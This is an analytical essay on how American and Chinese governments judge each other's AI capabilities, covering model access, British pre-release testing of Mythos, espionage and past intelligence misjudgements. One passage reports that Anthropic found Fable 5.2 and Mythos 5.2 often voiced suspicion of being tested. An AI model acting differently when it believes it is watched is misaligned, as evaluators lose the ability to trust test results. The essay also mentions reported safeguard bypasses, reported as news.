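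Claims that American companies make about themselves are harder to judge, because the companies also write for investors, customers and lawmakers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in an essay that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. In the same essay, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. An analyst who shares that view could dismiss a sincere forecast as lobbying, but taking the essay at face value could lead analysts to overestimate American AI. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Chinese technology media leaned towards believing the company's claims,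 and ChinaTalk found few observers who loudly doubted them.

### What Americans can read in return

American analysts have less material to work with, and there are fewer of them. China has closed several databases to foreigners since about 2021, and in February 2025 its internet regulator issued rules to control online information about the armed forces, according to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks. The Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025) lists "greater secrecy and obfuscation" among the features of China's current science policy.

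Washington also made some of its own material harder to reach. For decades the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated foreign news and journals, which scholars outside government could use. Cheng (2020), in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, wrote that people could read the output of its successor, the Open Source Center, only on government-approved computers. The War on the Rocks article proposes reviving a public translation service, focused on the Chinese military, through a body such as the Library of Congress.

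Chinese analysts can learn more about American data centres, chip policy and company finances than American analysts can learn about China's. But American analysts have better evidence of what China's best released models can do, because they can usually download them.

### Using and testing American models

People in China use American models despite the companies' bans. ChinaTalk reports that Claude Code is popular with Chinese programmers and that Chinese social media has many posts about Claude, although it is sometimes called "anti-China AI" because of the views of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. No official figures exist for the number of users.

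Chinese institutions also test American models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, runs a public ranking called OpenCompass that has included OpenAI's models alongside Chinese ones. Developers test them too, as DeepSeek did for its report on V4. Within days of a public American model's release, a Chinese ministry can probably find out how well the model writes software or solves mathematics problems.

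Hacking skills are harder to test because Anthropic's safeguards block high-risk requests to Fable. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic uses an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer blocked cybersecurity requests. A Chinese institute that tested Fable 5.2's hacking skills through an ordinary account would partly measure Opus 4.8 and could underestimate Fable.

Testing a model through an account also gives information to the other side. A Chinese agency that asks an American model a long series of questions about attacks on power stations reveals what it is worried about or planning. CAISI would face the same problem if it tested Alibaba's Qwen4-Max through an account.

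### Proven and alleged espionage

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while setting up a company in China. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it, so the verdict does not prove that Beijing directed him. The files would have helped a Chinese company build a better AI cluster, but officials would have learned little from them about how capable Google's models were.

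Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study for ITIF, argues that China's methods include hacking, technology transfer disguised as collaboration, and the use of insiders, and that insiders do the most damage. He is writing about American industry in general.

The most serious allegation about an AI model, that a China-linked group gained access to Mythos, is much less certain. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* quotes one unnamed person who said the White House restricted the model in June 2026 partly because of this suspicion. Semafor could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House learned of it. David Sacks gave a different reason. He said the government had received a warning that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem.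 Both reasons could be true, but nobody has published evidence for the first.

Two months later, The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that officials in Beijing were asking why Anthropic would not let China use its systems for normal purposes. That is slight evidence that the government had no regular access of its own, though a government with secret access might ask the same question to hide it.

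The American accusations of distillation are better documented. In public, China has mostly responded by attacking American policy. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that steal intellectual property, the Commerce Ministry said it would take "all necessary measures". After Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. A senior Chinese security official had published his own essay that weekend, accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

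### Models that outsiders cannot use

Tests of released models give only a lower bound on a country's AI ability, and this became a bigger problem for anyone watching the United States in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and said it would not release it publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected partners access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The named partners, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft, were all American.

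Anthropic also has models that it does not offer to outside customers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, compares the Mythos 5.2 system card with a recent report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for an internal model known as Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. The early version of Model 3 that METR tested was also better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. thezvi thinks Models 3 and 4 are fairly close in ability.

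A careful reader in Beijing could learn without spying that a stronger model existed and roughly how much it helped Anthropic's researchers, but would have no scores for its ability to carry out cyber attacks.

### How Britain got in

Developers voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test their models before release. Since 2023 it has built increasingly hard tests of hacking skill, so its opinion is useful to both developers and ministers. It was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, and it published its results within a week of the April announcement.

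The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on another simulated network, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result shows little about its ability to attack the equipment.

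Chinese officials could also read these results and use them to compare Chinese models with one they could not use. If the network and testing conditions were the same in July, Kimi K3, which averaged 17 steps, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, a model five months older.

Britain's access proved fragile. In mid-June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign entity. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models from everyone. Two weeks later the US government let it supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

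Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute first. It had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and British officials worried about a protectionist trend among American companies. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might also miss OpenAI's next models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute then tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release.

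Washington, not London, caused the brief interruption, and no dispute with the developers is known to have contributed. A government that relies on this kind of agreement also needs the consent of the developer's own government.

Early access also doesn't protect a government from surprise. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest test, a simulated network that took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and the network was breached on its first use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The models ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, an option ordinary customers don't have. Even so, the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

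A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than its other recent models, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Allies outside the arrangement

Other European governments learned much less in April. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting, reported that only Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI had not tested Mythos, but its head, Claudia Plattner, said conversations with the developers had given the agency significant insight into how the model worked. A spokesman for the Dutch cybersecurity agency said the effect of the flaws Mythos had found was difficult to verify without technical details.

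The European Commission then lobbied for access for itself and for European companies. In May it sent officials to San Francisco, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic wanted to add several dozen organisations to the trial, but the White House had just rejected the plan. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed American permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. OpenAI had already given the EU access to GPT-5.5 Cyber that month.

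Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Negotiations over what ENISA could do with it took months, and the June restrictions caused further delay. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

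| Government | What it could do to judge Mythos in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Britain | Tested Mythos Preview in April, missed Mythos 5.1 in September, tested the model behind 5.2 before its November release |
| Germany | Talked to the developers, but had not tested the model by mid-April |
| European Union | Received Mythos 5 by September, more than three months after Anthropic offered access, but not 5.1 |
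| China | Read public documents and other governments' results, with no authorised access |

The EU's experience suggests that a friendly government can negotiate for access to a restricted model and still fall a version behind. One version can make a large difference, since Mythos 5.2 found about twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1 when Mozilla scanned its Firefox browser.

### What Beijing did about Mythos

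Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon against China, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. They had few ways to find out how dangerous it was, such as reading Anthropic's documents and the results of the British tests, asking for access, or raising the matter in talks with Washington. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported at the end of August that the two governments expected to hold talks on AI before President Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September.

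Chinese officials considered sanctioning Anthropic or adding it to one of China's restricted-entity lists if Washington acted against Chinese developers, but they had little leverage because Anthropic does no business in China. Nvidia had far more to lose there when Chinese regulators summoned it over the H20 chip.

Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that China worries about American AI companies collecting customers' data and sharing it with the US government or military. A Chinese agency that tested Mythos on Anthropic's servers would have taken that risk.

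Beijing is also discussing the dangers of China's own models with Alibaba and other developers. In the summer Yuyuantantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, proposed that developers release future models in tiers, with tighter limits on access to the most powerful ones. If China adopted such a system, CAISI might no longer be able to download the strongest Chinese models, and Washington would have to judge them largely from documents, as Beijing had to do with Mythos.

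## How accurate past estimates have been

American officials once feared a German atomic bomb and a Soviet lead in missiles, and neither existed. More recently, a Chinese phone chip and a Chinese language model surprised many officials. Some of these errors happened because nobody in the government had the information, and others because officials misread or ignored information they had or could easily have found. More spying or trade can supply missing information, but it does little to help analysts who misread what they already have.

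### Huawei's phone chip

On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a 5G smartphone. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made its main chip with a 7-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips). The US government had tried since 2020 to hold SMIC at 10 nanometres. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the controls of October 2022 were meant to push Chinese factories back to technology older than 14 nanometres.

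There was good evidence that this would fail. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, three months before the new controls. TSMC had mass-produced such chips by 2018 without the extreme ultraviolet machines that Washington had kept out of China. Officials could therefore have known that 7-nanometre chips could be made without those machines and that SMIC was already making them.

Less evidence was available about how quickly SMIC would improve. Its first 7-nanometre chips were for mining cryptocurrency, and a phone processor is harder to make because it needs dense memory on the chip. SMIC mainly needed more practice with equipment it already owned. Taking apart each new chip would have shown SMIC's technical progress, but only the factory's own records would have shown how many chips worked. After the launch, Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half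 of them with the new chip.

CSIS warns against concluding that the controls were useless. They had failed to keep SMIC from advancing beyond 10 nanometres, but Huawei had sold 240 million phones in 2019.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intelligence agencies were "caught off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. He said they had been doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and had few sources inside Chinese technology companies.

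Much of the evidence was public. DeepSeek had been publishing papers on its main models for a year, and its technical report on V3, the base model for R1, came out in December 2024. One analyst told ChinaTalk that they had read that report and written about DeepSeek just after New Year, noting that the company was under no pressure to make money and had probably run its own data centre since 2019. Oliver Guest of IAPS pointed out that DeepSeek had drawn comment in some open sources even earlier.

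Anyone who read this material in early January would have known that DeepSeek was a serious developer that used its chips efficiently, but not how well R1 reasoned or how many chips the company owned. A source inside DeepSeek might have supplied both, so Warner's complaint about collection is partly right. But the agencies could have avoided most of the surprise by reading DeepSeek's papers and testing V3. Warner's criticism is better evidence than the public alarm because he sees classified reports.

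The reaction then went too far the other way. CFR's *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition* describes the alarm at the idea that DeepSeek had succeeded without Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Nvidia briefly lost about $600 billion in market value. Early reports put the model's cost at $6 million, but the AI Futures Project cites later analysis that puts the real cost nearer $1.6 billion. The two figures probably measure different things, since $6 million is about what it would cost to rent the chip-hours in DeepSeek's report, and the larger figure is more plausible as the company's total hardware spending.

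### The missile gap

Sputnik, the first satellite, had a similar effect in October 1957. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, show that the CIA had warned President Eisenhower, but the launch astonished the public. Two months later the American agencies issued their highest forecast of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the sequence:

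| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time, revised down later |

The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles in 1961, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The United States had about 40. Even the 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* records that all the agencies on the US Intelligence Board had agreed that more than 200 was unlikely, so none of them seems to have thought the range far too high.

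American analysts knew a lot about the Soviet missile because they had monitored its test flights and photographed the test range, but their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", in the words of a CIA briefing note from early 1961. The estimators would have preferred to give no numbers, but they thought the threat was too serious to leave them out. They based their numbers on what Soviet industry could make and how much Moscow could be expected to want the missiles. They also decided that a lack of evidence of deployment did not mean the Soviets had deployed no missiles. The CIA had consulted 40 outside missile experts in 1958 and 1959.

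Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. American analysts corrected their overestimate of Soviet missile numbers in 1961, once they had satellite photographs of the country and a spy in Soviet military intelligence. The mistaken belief in a missile gap therefore arose mainly because analysts lacked information. Judgement also played a part, because British analysts with much the same raw intelligence made more accurate ICBM forecasts.

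Officials also confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it would build. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, began giving Congress a probable figure instead of a theoretical maximum only in January 1960. An analyst of Chinese AI could make the same mistake by estimating Huawei's output from SMIC's wafer capacity alone.

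American forecasts of Soviet forces were sometimes too low, although the missile gap has become the standard warning against exaggerating a rival. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, compared 51 official predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, made from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviet Union deployed. He found that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, when it overestimated Soviet ICBMs. Even during the gap, it underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly enough to offset the ICBM error. Analysts who have just discovered an overestimate may therefore overcorrect. Wohlstetter was arguing against people who blamed exaggerated American fears for the arms race, but he tested the forecasts against later counts.

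### The German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory of the American atomic project, warned that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943" if they knew what the Americans knew. He had no intelligence about the German programme, according to Restricted Data, a historian's blog on nuclear secrecy, and assumed that German scientists were as able as his own.

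Compton correctly judged what the Germans knew but not what they would do with it. That same month, German officials concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Germany continued a modest programme of reactor research.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had correctly concluded that Germany was unlikely to build an atomic bomb. It had a spy at a German scientific publisher, could easily account for the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 but would not treat the question as settled while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. Allied investigators who followed the troops into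 Europe concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb, but Groves seems to have had some doubt until spring 1945.

The failure in 1942 was in collecting intelligence. In 1944 Groves had the right information and mostly believed it, but he didn't act on it because he thought the consequences of being wrong were too serious. This caution also suited him, because a possible German bomb could justify almost any spending on his own project. The Manhattan Project used 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. According to the Bulletin article, the scientists were still right to start in 1942, given how little they knew.

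### AI forecasts that can now be scored

Three months after R1 came out, Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing at the research organisation RAND, predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would probably match American model capabilities during 2025. He was trying to prevent another panic, and argued that the United States would keep roughly ten times China's compute and could therefore use AI much more widely. The AI Futures Project also made several forecasts in 2025, and the Commerce Department made one about Huawei.

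| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Heim: China probably matches American models in 2025 | Wrong overall. Chinese models matched American ones on some public tests but trailed in software and hacking |
| AI Futures Project: China stays three to six months behind through 2028 | Roughly right so far. Most estimates in 2026 were between four and eight months |
| AI Futures Project: China keeps about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips through 2027 | Close. ChinaTalk estimated 14% in April 2026 |
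| AI Futures Project's scenario: China starts pooling its compute in one national project in 2026 | No public sign of it, though a pooled project would be hard to see |
| Commerce Department: Huawei makes 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | Probably far too low. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 |

Heim made the forecast when public rankings showed the gap closing. Private tests would have been a useful check, but CAISI did not publish its first results on DeepSeek until September 2025. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site summarising a *Foreign Policy* article, says that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Heim's estimate of compute has held up better, since most later estimates of the American lead range from about six to one to well over ten to one.

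The Huawei forecast may have failed because it left out the dies and memory that Huawei had already obtained abroad. Epoch's figure is also an estimate.

These forecasts are too few to show whether outside analysts generally estimate too high or too low. The AI Futures Project's forecasts were also partly predictions that little would change, which are easier to get right over 18 months than over five years.

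### Who gains from the estimate

The Air Force gave the highest figures throughout the missile gap and stood to benefit from a larger American missile programme. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Day calls it a myth that Kennedy was not told the real numbers until he became president. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why, Khrushchev said that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

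Several parties also stand to gain from particular estimates of Chinese AI. Nvidia's case for selling to China is stronger if Huawei looks like a formidable competitor. The Commerce Department runs the export controls, which look more successful if Huawei's output is low. American AI companies benefit if officials think China is close behind, because officials may then be less willing to regulate them and more willing to restrict their Chinese competitors. Chinese developers win customers by appearing close to the frontier. The Cipher Brief reports that DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the best American models, whereas CAISI measured a gap of eight months.

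Campaigners also choose which numbers to stress. The AI Futures Project worries most about AI systems that escape human control, and would prefer an international agreement to a race. It argues that stricter chip enforcement could decide who leads, so an estimate that small differences in compute matter a great deal supports its case.

A source with a stake in an estimate may still be right. High estimates of Huawei's output suited Nvidia, but Epoch's later figure is closer to those estimates than to the Commerce Department's. Evidence deserves extra weight when it hurts whoever publishes it, as with DeepSeek's own figures showing Huawei's chip well behind a competitor's.

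AI is also easier to exaggerate than missiles. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin, argues that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and that rivals may then spend heavily trying to copy something that does not work. Anyone can test a published model, so the risk is greatest with military systems and models that developers keep private.

### Does worry follow the measured gap?

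Qian argued in December 2026 that American models have stayed months ahead on general tests, yet people in Washington keep saying that China is catching up or may win. Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played remarks by two cabinet secretaries in June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

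Both statements can be true, since a leader may still fear losing. Qian argues that the fear comes from six beliefs that have little to do with the measured gap. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its results (commercial products, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy). Qian thinks many people treat China's ambitions as achievements and a few striking examples as typical.

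China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot make up for missing chips. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so Chinese and American developers start with largely the same, mostly Western, web data. Developers increasingly improve their models with later training on specialised data, some of which Chinese laboratories still buy. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

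The argument matters because Anthropic's Dario Amodei has claimed that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. If they never feel their lead is large enough, they will never slow down.

Qian's evidence about worry comes from conversations in Washington and public statements. It shows that people worry despite a lead, but it does not compare how worry and the gap changed over time. R1, which narrowed the gap, also caused the greatest alarm.

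A government should not base its level of concern on the measured gap alone. China may have stronger models that it has not released, although Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that the true gap could be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest. China could also be faster to put a weaker model to military use. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology said in 2025 that there was still a "huge gap in our understanding" of how far China had gone in using DeepSeek for military and intelligence work. And if AI soon speeds up AI research, as the AI Futures Project expects, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

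Those are good reasons to collect more intelligence but weaker reasons to assume that China is about to win. The missile estimators also argued that the threat was grave and that missing evidence proved nothing, and that argument can support almost any estimate. Someone who worries about hidden Chinese models should be able to say what finding would reassure them, such as several years in which every new Chinese release trails by about the same amount.

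The spread of AI is the hardest part of the reply for Qian to answer, because tests of frontier models do not measure it. According to Minval, Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots last year, more than the rest of the world combined. But Qian is asking whether the United States can risk slowing down at the frontier, and Chinese factories can adopt robots and existing models whether or not American laboratories pause.

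### Would more trade have prevented the surprises?

Trade would have done little to correct the two overestimates. Analysts most needed to know that German and Soviet leaders had decided to build less than they could have, and a foreign supplier would have been unlikely to hear of those decisions.

A good deal of trade with Huawei was still going on. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. Officials had to presume denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below. Suppliers pointed out that nearly all such equipment could also make older chips, and the department frequently approved their applications. It therefore had records showing that SMIC was legally buying machines that could make 7-nanometre chips.

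American engineers working inside SMIC might have seen things that the paperwork didn't show. They had to leave after October 2022, and SMIC improved its 7-nanometre process considerably between July 2022 and the launch of the phone. An engineer who serviced its machines could have noticed rising output. This is the strongest example of a surprise that continued trade might have reduced, but it is uncertain because Washington had already begun refusing most licences for SMIC's most advanced factories in August 2021, and the engineers' employers wanted to keep selling.

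Nvidia, the seller, knew a great deal about DeepSeek. Its staff had helped DeepSeek train efficiently on H800 chips, according to records obtained by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Nvidia also proposed offering DeepSeek as a product for businesses to run on Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Nvidia described the relationship as a way to improve its own products, according to House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

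There is no public sign that Nvidia told the government any of this before DeepSeek released R1. The committee's letter about the records is dated 28 January 2026, a year after the release.
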